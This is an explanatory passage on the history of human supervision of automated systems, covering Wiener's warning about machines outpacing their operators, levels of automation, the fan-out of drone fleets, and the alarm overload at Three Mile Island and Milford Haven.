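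Trist's history repeatedly describes managers who were reluctant to share power. In 1953, workers at a textile company in Ahmedabad, India, reorganised work on the automatic looms into groups, and the arrangement lasted for decades. Other mills did not copy it, and the head of the textile union told Trist that their owners did not want to share power. Trist also suggested that unconscious envy of innovators played a part, but his evidence can be explained well enough without it.

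Workers, too, could object to self-managing groups. When an American coal mine tried them in the 1970s, productivity and safety improved, but miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those inside it. The dispute split the union, and the method did not spread through the mine.

Governments were more enthusiastic for a while. Norway began a national programme in 1962 and later gave workers a legal right to demand varied jobs in which they could make some decisions. Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 workplace projects by 1973, and Volvo's Kalmar plant replaced the assembly line with groups that each built an entire car. But Swedish groups separated by distance or working hours had more trouble coordinating than a conventional bureaucracy did, and they needed excellent information systems. Mumford concludes that few of the companies that tried to restructure in the 1970s had any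 long-term success.

In British mining, the older tradition of group work outlasted the official experiments. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that it survived new pay systems and new machines, and that miners finally lost it when full automation arrived with surveillance systems that let management see their work. The miners' authority had apparently depended in part on nobody above ground being able to see what they were doing.

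### Wiener's argument about fast machines

Longwall miners received information too late because it had to pass from shift to shift. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that automatic machines could create the same problem by working faster than anyone could follow. He began by disputing the belief that a machine can do only what people put into it and that people can therefore always correct it.

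His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine can surprise its maker. Programs that learned to play checkers were beating the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training.
2. People may be able to understand any such machine eventually, but this could take much longer than the machine takes to finish its task.
3. Criticism of what the machine is doing may therefore arrive when it no longer matters. A driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall.
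4. Having the power to intervene does not solve the problem, because people act on feedback. They also need information that tells them when to intervene.
5. If people cannot intervene in time, they must make sure beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

Wiener illustrated the fourth step with patients who have locomotor ataxia. Their muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly good, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. An operator who has a working off switch but no idea when to press it has a similar problem.

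Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 20,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. After 180 days it has 3.6 million too many. An off switch that takes an hour to work would add only about 830 more. If the owner saw the problem in sales figures after 30 days and stopped production then, that would prevent 3 million of the excess bottles.

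The example also shows that a machine can be dangerous without being very fast, if it acts faster than its owner learns the consequences. Six months is plenty of time to turn off a factory, but the owner may not learn of the problem until then. Wiener noted that this trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales. Stock exchanges later had the same problem in events that lasted only minutes.

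His fifth step has its own weakness, because people who cannot foresee what a machine will do may also be unable to specify every consequence they want it to avoid. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what somebody wished for, with terrible results. Checking the purpose in advance helps, but people still need to be able to correct the machine later.

### Samuel's reply

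Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the leading checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He insisted that "a machine is not a genie", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Its apparent intentions, in his view, are either the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer supplied.

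Samuel (1962) held to this view in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still described the fears as largely unjustified and objected to people who blamed computers for human failings. He admitted that computers had advanced far beyond what Wiener had expected in the early 1950s, and thought this would have made Wiener even more anxious.

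Samuel was right that the responsibility lies with people, and that a machine needs no will of its own to be useful or dangerous. But most of Wiener's argument still holds. The bottle factory, which has no intentions beyond its programmer's, ruins its owner by following instructions that the owner does not know have become harmful. Samuel's own program followed the rules he had given it and could still make moves he had not foreseen. An operator who cannot work out a program's result in time gains little from knowing that the result follows from the program.

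### Whether automation removes skill

Wiener and Samuel argued about whether people could stay in charge of a machine. Researchers who visited factories studied how machines changed the work of the people alongside them, and found that skill rose in some cases and fell in others.

In the late 1930s, Trist saw the jute industry in Dundee reorganise its spinning. Some workers lost their jobs. Those who remained had less skilled work and closer supervision, and some of them said they might as well be unemployed. In the power stations and chemical plants that Tavistock studied around 1960, by contrast, workers needed less manual skill but more understanding, because they no longer handled the material themselves and instead had to interpret instruments and keep a complicated process steady.

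James Bright of Harvard Business School made the most systematic early attempt to find out whether automation demanded more skilled workers, as many people expected. For *Automation and Management* (1958), he studied thirteen highly automated production systems and graded machinery on a seventeen-step scale, from work by hand to machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust themselves. He found that the need for skill often rose at first, because somebody had to set up and guide a powerful machine. Once the machine could measure its own output and correct its own errors, the operator usually needed less skill than before. Some maintenance workers had to learn more, but the general rise in skill that people had predicted did not appear.

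In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, used Bright's findings to support the stronger claim that managers deliberately separate planning work from doing it, because workers who understand the whole job are expensive and hard to control. He traced the policy to Frederick Taylor, who had urged managers to collect skilled workers' knowledge and do the planning themselves. When a computer program runs a metalworking machine, for example, a programmer in an office can make decisions that the machinist used to make.

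Bright's results do not show that managers chose machines to gain control, since managers who wanted only cheaper or more consistent products might choose the same ones. Better evidence would come from cases where management rejected skilled, self-managing work that was at least as productive, and the coal studies provide some. The regional board that shut down the Haighmoor research was tightening managerial control and feared a shift in power. But a manager devised the technical plan for the Haighmoor seam, and the Ahmedabad company kept its groups because they worked. Control seems to be a motive for removing skill from jobs, but not one that always outweighs the others.

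Shoshana Zuboff complicated the dispute further in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She visited pulp and paper mills that had moved their operators from the shop floor to computerised control rooms. Experienced men had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and had checked pulp by touching it. Now they had to infer the same things from numbers on a screen. Zuboff called the old abilities action-centred skills and the new ones intellective skills. Whether the operators developed the new skills depended heavily on management. The computers could replace their judgement or, if managers shared the information and the authority that went with it, could give them a better understanding of the process than they had ever had.

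Averages can hide these changes. A factory might have 80 operators whose jobs need a skill level of 5 and 20 technicians whose jobs need 8, for an average of 5.6. New machinery then lowers the operators' jobs to level 4, and the factory now employs 40 operators and 40 technicians. The average rises to 6.0, although no job has become more demanding and every operator's job has become less so. Researchers could therefore report either deskilling or rising skill at the same factory, depending on whether they studied the operators or averaged across all employees.

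Larger data sets suggest that the kind of task matters more than any overall trend. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane examined American work from 1960 to 1998. In industries that adopted computers, people did less routine manual and clerical work and more that involved solving problems and dealing with other people. This pattern fits both Bright's operators and the Tavistock's power-station workers.

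### Jobs that need less skill and people who have less

All these studies measure the skill that jobs require, which is different from the skill that people have. When a machinist's lathe starts running from a program, the job immediately requires less skill, but the machinist is as skilled as before. The machinist may get worse over the years for lack of practice, which is called skill decay. People can also get out of practice in jobs that still require as much skill as ever.

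A workforce can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if the people who know it retire and their replacements have never learned it. The Haighmoor miners were able to revive group working because people still remembered the practices of the hand-working days, although decades of mechanisation had removed those practices from most jobs.

Researchers can also misjudge how much skill an operator needs to keep control of an automated plant. If they watch the plant, they will correctly record that the operator needs little skill on ordinary days, but the same operator may need a great deal when the automatic equipment fails.

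## From steering to supervising: the limits of one operator, 1950s onward

While sociologists debated how much skill machines required, engineers were trying to describe a skilled person's behavior with an equation. Aircraft designers could calculate how an aircraft would respond to its controls, but not what the pilot would do next. The British researchers W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan thought it was almost impossible to describe the pilot mathematically, because pilots change their methods to suit each aircraft.

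The Second World War brought weapons that a person had to aim continuously. Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, measured how people steered a power-driven gun, hoping to find a simple rule relating their movements to the aiming error. By 1957, according to McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), researchers had models that could predict how a person would steer.

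### The crossover model

In one demonstration, an instructor pilot moved a stick to correct the position of a simulated machine, watching a screen that showed only the error, the gap between where the machine was and where it should have been. When the stick set the machine's speed, the pilot moved it in proportion to the error, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. When the stick set the machine's acceleration, as on a spacecraft that keeps turning until the pilot stops it, the same method would have made the machine overshoot. The pilot responded instead to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds.

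Crowley and Skan were right that pilots adapt. But the pilot's adjustments cancelled out the differences between the machines, so that pilot and machine together behaved in much the same way each time. The pair removed the error at a speed proportional to what the error had been a moment earlier. McRuer and Krendel call this the crossover model:

**combined response of person and machine ≈ ω_c·e^(−jωτ) / (jω)**

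- **ω** is how fast the error swings back and forth, in radians per second. One full swing is 2π radians, or about 6.3.
- **τ** is the delay in seconds before the person's response takes effect, and e^(−jωτ) is the mathematical form of that delay.
- **j** is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. Dividing by jω means that corrections build up for as long as the error lasts, which puts them a quarter of a swing behind it.
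- **ω_c** is the crossover frequency, which measures how strongly the person corrects. If ω_c is 3 and the error is 10 centimetres, the machine moves back at 30 centimetres a second.

Feedback works well on errors that swing more slowly than ω_c and does little about faster ones. A person who wants smaller errors therefore has to raise ω_c by correcting more strongly, and practice does raise it. The delay limits how far this can go. The safety margin, called the phase margin, is:

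**phase margin = 90° − ω_c·τ (converted to degrees)**

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the phase lag ω_c·τ is 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 38 degrees. Another 0.22 seconds of delay would eliminate that margin, so a slow video link could make the same person's steering unstable.

If the person corrects more strongly, the margin reaches zero near 5.2 radians per second. At that frequency a full swing takes 1.2 seconds, so the 0.3-second delay is a quarter of a swing. The loop already lags by another quarter, so each correction comes half a swing late. By then the error has reversed, and the correction adds to it. The swings continue, and they grow if the person corrects more strongly still.

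The limit also depends on the type of machine. With the delays measured in the demonstration, the loop would become unstable at about 11 radians per second when the stick sets speed, and at less than 4 when it sets acceleration, even though the pilot is equally skilled in both cases. McRuer and Krendel add that adapting to a difficult machine takes concentration and leaves the pilot less able to deal with anything unexpected.

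The crossover model describes a well-practised person correcting one visible error and doing little else. So engineers needed other ways to find the limits of someone who tells a machine where to go and then checks on it occasionally.

### Handing the steering to a computer

Sound takes a second to travel 1.5 kilometres through seawater, so someone steering an undersea vehicle by sound signals from that distance waits at least two seconds to see the result of each command. Adding that wait, which practice cannot shorten, to the operator's own 0.3-second delay lowers the limit to about 0.7 radians per second, or one swing every nine seconds.

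One solution is supervisory control, in which a computer in the vehicle does the fast steering while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how this might work for undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. No robot could yet do undersea work alone, so they recommended adding modest computer assistance and leaving the planning and decisions to people.

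*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers concentrated first on displays and controls, then on models of the whole control loop, including the person, and finally on computers that help people make decisions and carry them out.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also graded the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. The scale is best known in the slightly reworded form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

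| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if the person asks |
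| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to an operator who is busy or distracted, because at level 6 the computer no longer waits for approval and goes ahead unless the operator vetoes its plan. If it allows 20 seconds for a veto and the operator needs 30 to understand the plan, the system in practice works at level 7.

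A single number cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a job and leaves others to people. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A power plant's computer might gather and analyse readings almost without help, leave the choice of action to the operator, and then open the valves by itself. They argued that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. They wanted designers to judge each arrangement first by its effects on people, including their workload, skill and knowledge of what is going on.

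### What the levels leave out

Many researchers hoped that the level of automation would predict how well people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found little evidence of this in complex work. An influential review had pooled 18 experiments, but only four tested anyone other than students. In those four and in Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, the level of automation had no consistent relationship with performance or workload. The nuclear operators knew more about the state of the plant when more of the procedure was automatic, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The levels may still predict how students do on simple laboratory tasks.

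Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in levels, then dropped the ranking when they ran into practical difficulty using it. A pilot can let the autopilot hold the heading and work the throttle by hand, or steer by hand and automate the throttle, and neither combination is clearly the higher level.

The levels also define who does each task but not what the person and the machine need from each other. Moving from level 5 to level 6 gives the operator a deadline and requires the computer to present its plan clearly enough for somebody to judge it in time, even though the transfer of authority looks small. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation, and whether the rest should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance in the research on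 levels.

The scale also implies that each higher level takes control away from the person, but an autopilot that holds the altitude can give the pilot more control by freeing time to plan the flight. The scale is useful for specifying who can stop an action and how, but to find out whether operators will cope, a designer has to test them with the actual system.

### How often a supervisor has to look

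A supervisor usually has more instruments than one person can watch at once. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders used the sampling theorem from communication engineering to calculate how often a supervisor has to look at each one. If a pointer's fastest movement repeats W times a second, the supervisor has to look at least 2W times a second to reconstruct its motion. For example, if a pointer swings back and forth at most once every 10 seconds, the supervisor has to look at it every 5 seconds.

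Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, close to the rate the theory predicted. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) described this line of research for NASA in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*.

People followed the theory less closely in experiments with six dials, where the rate of looking at each dial was 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theorem requires and at the slowest about three times as often. They may have forgotten what the slow dials showed and gone back to check. In both arrangements the theorem requires 2.4 looks a second in total, which leaves 0.42 seconds for each look, including the time to move the eyes.

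In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018), Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated Senders's six-dial test with 86 people and a modern eye tracker. On average, people looked at each dial about as often as Senders found. But whether they looked at a dial at a given moment depended on its pointer's position and speed, not on a regular schedule. Their average rates were closer to the theoretical ones when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display.

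Paul Fitts recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and took frequent glances as a sign that an instrument was important. His findings influenced the standard layout of cockpit instruments. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may just have looked most at the pointers that moved fastest. If movement attracts the eye, operators will presumably look less often at an instrument that has frozen because of a fault, when they should be checking it more. Alarms can direct the operator's attention, provided that too many do not sound at once, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

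### How many machines one person can supervise

Robots that work alone for minutes at a time raised the same question on a larger scale. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and then Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a way to estimate how many machines one person can run, a number they called the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, during which a machine works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, during which the operator deals with it:

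**machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a machine can work unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can run 10 of them, because nine work alone while the operator deals with the tenth. The same calculation applies to drones, robot arms and AI agents.

The neglect time depends partly on what counts as acceptable work, because a robot's work usually gets worse the longer its operator ignores it. If a stricter employer decides that the work is no longer good enough after 4 minutes, the neglect time falls from 9 to 4 and the fan-out from 10 to 5, with the same robot and operator. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed the related idea of neglect tolerance in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*.

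Mary Cummings and colleagues extended the formula to include waiting, because a machine that needs help may sit idle until the operator notices it, finishes with another machine and works out what is wrong:

**machines per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

Two minutes of waiting reduce the fan-out in the example from 10 to 4, since 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. If the operator spends those two minutes working out what is wrong, the operator's time does limit the fan-out to 4. If the machines are only waiting their turn, the operator still spends one minute on each, and the lower number depends on a judgement that idle machines are too costly or too dangerous.

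That judgement depends on the job. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes one person who serves a queue of robot arms, demonstrating the steps that the arms cannot do alone. The number of arms must be at least one plus the ratio of the person's working rate to one arm's rate. This is the original formula in another form. It gives a minimum here, because a waiting arm does no harm and the designers want the person to be always busy, but for drones near buildings it is closer to a maximum.

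### Tests with robots and drones

When Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They expected this number to vary greatly with the task. In the 2014 experiments, which used large swarms of simple robots, the benefit never levelled off for some tasks. This makes sense if people control a swarm as a group, because one order to a hundred robots takes no more attention than one order to ten.

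A more recent experiment, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), compared the formula's prediction with what supervisors knew. Its mixed-reality display shows drones flying around a miniature city. In a simulated building inspection, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 25 seconds. Because the first figure includes the interaction itself, dividing it by the second gives the fan-out, which was 10.6 drones.

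Six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions. The experimenters paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked about the mission and the drones. A perfect set of answers scored 1.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
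| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The formula did well when judged by output. Each drone was almost as productive in a group of ten as in a group of five, and productivity per drone fell only with fifteen. Part of that fall may have come from a shortage of work, since the fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 available points.

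But the pilots' knowledge of their drones had already dropped sharply at ten drones, a number the formula counts as within one person's capacity. With fifteen, several pilots stopped trying to follow the details. One described giving up on planning the inspection in order to keep the drones safe, and another ran repeatedly through a mental checklist. Most of the professionals thought five was realistic for real flights. Six people are too few to establish an exact limit, but the results suggest that a fleet can keep getting work done after its supervisor has lost track of it.

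### When several machines need help at once

The basic formula uses averages and is exact only if the machines need help one at a time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) criticised this assumption in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* and noted that the formula also leaves out false alarms, which take up the operator's attention without helping any machine.

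Ordinary bad luck is enough to cause queues. Suppose the machines still average 9 minutes alone and 1 minute of attention, but both times vary at random. A standard queueing model, which assumes that the times follow exponential distributions, then gives:

| Machines | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention | Share of time at least one machine is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
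| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 11% |
| 6 | 56% | 43 seconds | 27% |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 65% |

The two-minute wait that cut the fan-out to 4 in the earlier example is the average wait with ten machines. With only four machines the wait would be much shorter, so 4 is too low. Because the wait depends on the number of machines, the two have to be calculated together, which here gives a fan-out of about six. A wait measured in one fleet will give the wrong answer if it is used to plan a fleet of another size.

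Machines can also fail together from a shared cause. A storm or a loss of GPS can affect a whole fleet at once, even if each drone needs help only once every ten minutes on average. Suppose ten drones each need a one-minute correction at the same moment and will crash after three minutes without it. The operator can save three. The limit in this case is how many corrections fit into the time before harm, not the fan-out of 10.

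Training might shorten each correction a little, but it would have to cut them to 18 seconds to save all ten drones. Having the drones wait safely is more practical. Xu and colleagues programmed theirs to hold position after losing GPS. If each drone can hover safely for ten minutes, one operator has time to reach the whole fleet, as long as the batteries last.

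## Three Mile Island and alarm overload, 1979 onward

A single fault in a power station can set off many alarms at once. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An alarm sounded in the control room, where Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were on duty, and about a hundred more followed within minutes.

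Designers had planned for a loss of feedwater, and at first the automatic equipment dealt with it. The turbine shut down. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing about 6 percent of the former heat, so the core still needed cooling.

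### The stuck valve and the misleading water level

Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open. A light on the panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, because nothing connected the light to the valve's position. The plant had added the light after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier.

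Emergency pumps had started, but a closed valve in each of the two lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights showing that the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The delay did little damage by itself, though it took up the crew's attention.

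The instrument that misled the operators most showed the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. Normally the rest of the system is full of water and only this tank has steam at the top, so its level indicates how much water the whole system contains. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill with water, because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam.

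The level was now rising. Two minutes into the accident, emergency injection pumps came on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Frederick thought this was too much. About two and a half minutes later he shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Soon afterwards, the pressure fell so low that the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam took up space and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the water level there kept rising while the reactor was losing water. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The injection pumps could have more than replaced this water at full flow, but not at the rate Frederick had set.

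Other signs of the leak appeared over the next hour:

| Time | What the crew could observe | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Water was leaking from somewhere |
| 4:20 | More neutrons than normal in the core | Steam was displacing water around the fuel |
| About 4:20 | Heat and pressure rising in the reactor building | Steam was escaping into it |
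| After 5:00 | Severe shaking in the four main coolant pumps | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The crew feared that the shaking would wreck the pumps, so they turned them off, as their training required, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve on the same pipe as the stuck one. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and Frederick once said that the crew had run out of other things to try. Almost another hour passed before they restored the full flow of water.

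The reactor partially melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls the accident the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The operators had more than two hours to close the backup valve and needed nobody's permission to do it. If they had known that the relief valve was open, they could have stopped the leak with that one action. They mainly lacked knowledge of the plant's current state, but they also lacked a good mental model of the plant, because nobody had specifically trained them in the dangers of water boiling in the core. A better display of the pressure and temperature would have helped only if they had understood what the two readings meant together.

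### Why the inquiry looked beyond operator error

Other investigations concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it also asked why trained and licensed people had turned it off.

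Its best evidence was a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the water level rose as the pressure fell. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Since two crews had made the same mistake, the cause was unlikely to be the carelessness of one crew.

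Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the plant's supplier, urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the operators. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants Babcock & Wilcox supplied, and the company had not told its customers.

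The designers had also concentrated on large leaks when small ones needed more attention. If a large pipe breaks, water escapes too quickly for operators to do much, so the equipment has to respond automatically. A small leak leaves time for people to act, which makes their instruments and training much more important. A government study had found in 1974 that small leaks were far more likely than large ones and could do as much damage, but the regulator made little systematic use of it.

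The Commission found that control room operators could not suppress the unimportant alarms among the hundred or more that sounded. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. In 1978, an operator had complained to his superiors about the room, without result.

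The alarms were hard to use even during normal operation. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A lit alarm therefore did not necessarily mean a new problem, and operators had to remember which ones were already on. Faust said afterwards that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

The inquiry found that inappropriate operator action was the main reason a minor incident became a serious accident. But it also judged that, with so many deficiencies in training, procedures and design, an accident like this was bound to happen eventually. People could correct these deficiencies, but the sociologist Charles Perrow later argued that some accidents are unavoidable even in well-run plants.

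### Changing the control room, the procedures and the training

The Commission's members disagreed about whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but all thought that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage. The NRC then required utilities to review their control rooms against human factors guidelines and to have instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open or shut.

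A second new instrument showed how close the reactor's cooling water was to boiling. At the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 647°F, so water at 580°F is about 67 degrees below boiling. If the pressure falls to 1,350 pounds, the boiling point drops to about 582°F, and the margin shrinks to about 2 degrees even though the water temperature has not changed. The operators at Three Mile Island could see the pressure and the temperature, but they would have had to work out the margin themselves.

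Utilities also had to install safety displays that brought the most important readings together in one place. By 1988, after about 50 audits, auditors had found no serious safety problems, but roughly 70 percent of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement.

The change in emergency procedures was more fundamental. Under the old approach, operators first had to identify the accident and then find the procedure for it. If they misidentified it, they could follow the wrong procedure. Under the new procedures, operators respond to symptoms. If the cooling water is too close to boiling, for example, they keep injecting water whether the cause is a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or something they have not identified.

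This is a practical way around Ashby's law, but it works only if many faults call for the same response and the instruments are correct. The operators still have to find the cause eventually, but they can do so while the core is safely under water.

Training also changed. The crew had never met this combination of events, either in the plant or in a simulator. A year after the accident, Time magazine quoted Loring Mills of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, admitting that companies had trained people as if plants always ran correctly. Instructors now gave trainees situations they did not expect. Simulators let crews practise on accidents that would be too dangerous to stage in a real reactor. Regulators later combined simulators with rules on how much practice operators need.

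### The Milford Haven explosion

Other industries were slower to change. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and its operators spent about five hours trying to keep one of the units running. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into the flare system, which was meant to burn off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

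Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators had to deal with them. If each alarm took one operator 30 seconds to read, understand and handle, the pair could have handled only 44. The priority labels did little to help them choose, because the system classed 87 percent of its alarms as high priority.

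Like the operators at Three Mile Island, those at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven had wrong information about a valve and so many alarms that they could not find the mistake. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, that maintenance was inadequate, and that the operators should have shut the unit down. A shutdown would have given them time to work out what was wrong.

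### How one fault becomes a flood

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. It does not require many things to go wrong. Suppose the pump that supplies cooling water to six vessels in a chemical plant breaks down:

1. Two alarms report that the pump has stopped and that the water pressure is low.
2. Each vessel warms up and sets off a temperature alarm and a pressure alarm, which adds 12.
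3. The automatic safety system shuts all six vessels down. Each shutdown sets off five more alarms, for low flow, closed valves and so on, which adds 30.
4. The level in one tank hovers around its alarm limit and crosses it four times a minute, which adds 40 alarms in ten minutes.

The operator gets 84 alarms from one broken pump. An engineer could have justified each alarm during design, since low flow in a running vessel is worth knowing about. There are so many alarms because the parts are connected, which nobody sees by reviewing alarms one at a time.

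Most of these alarms are unnecessary. The computer can suppress the 30 that follow the shutdown, because they report the expected results of the safety system working as designed. A gap between the level that turns the tank's alarm on and the level that turns it off would replace 40 alarms with one, leaving 15 in total. Combining the two alarms on each vessel would reduce the total to 9 and make the broken pump easy to find.

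Suppressing alarms is also risky, because the computer hides what its designers expect to be harmless, which may not be harmless in a real accident. Designers might treat low feedwater as a normal consequence of a reactor shutdown and suppress the warning. At Three Mile Island, such a rule would have made the closed emergency valves even harder to discover.

### Standards and target rates

After Milford Haven, HSE published an information sheet, *Better Alarm Handling*, in 2000. It advised companies to find out whether they had a problem, decide what to do about it, and then check the results, according to the summary in *Alarm management* on the Human Factors 101 website. *Alarm management* also notes that alarms are much easier to design well at the start than to fix later.

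Current guidance is stricter about what should count as an alarm. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to complete that response before the situation gets worse.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, set target rates in its Publication 191, which first appeared in 1999. For one operator, they are roughly:

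| Situation | Alarm rate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Less than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | 1 in 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Excessive |

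Milford Haven's final rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009 and an international one, IEC 62682, in 2014. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) combines the American and British guidance in its definitions. For example, a flood can begin when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds prevents a rate that hovers around ten from counting as separate floods, just as a gap steadies the alarm on the tank.

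These numbers are useful benchmarks, but no fixed rate can suit every plant. Ten alarms that all point to one broken pump may be easier to handle than three that seem to contradict each other.

Averages can also hide an alarm flood. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target of one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive together during an emergency. A faulty sensor can instead inflate the average. In a university thesis, Hills compared alarm records from two companies with the three standards and found that alarms repeating at high frequency corrupt the performance measurements. If one loose wire produces 1,000 of a plant's 1,100 daily alarms, repairing it will cut the total by 91 percent but may not help the operator in an emergency.

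### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a detector checks a machine 100,000 times, and a fault is present in one check in 1,000. It catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong.

- There are 100 checks with a fault, and the detector catches 99.
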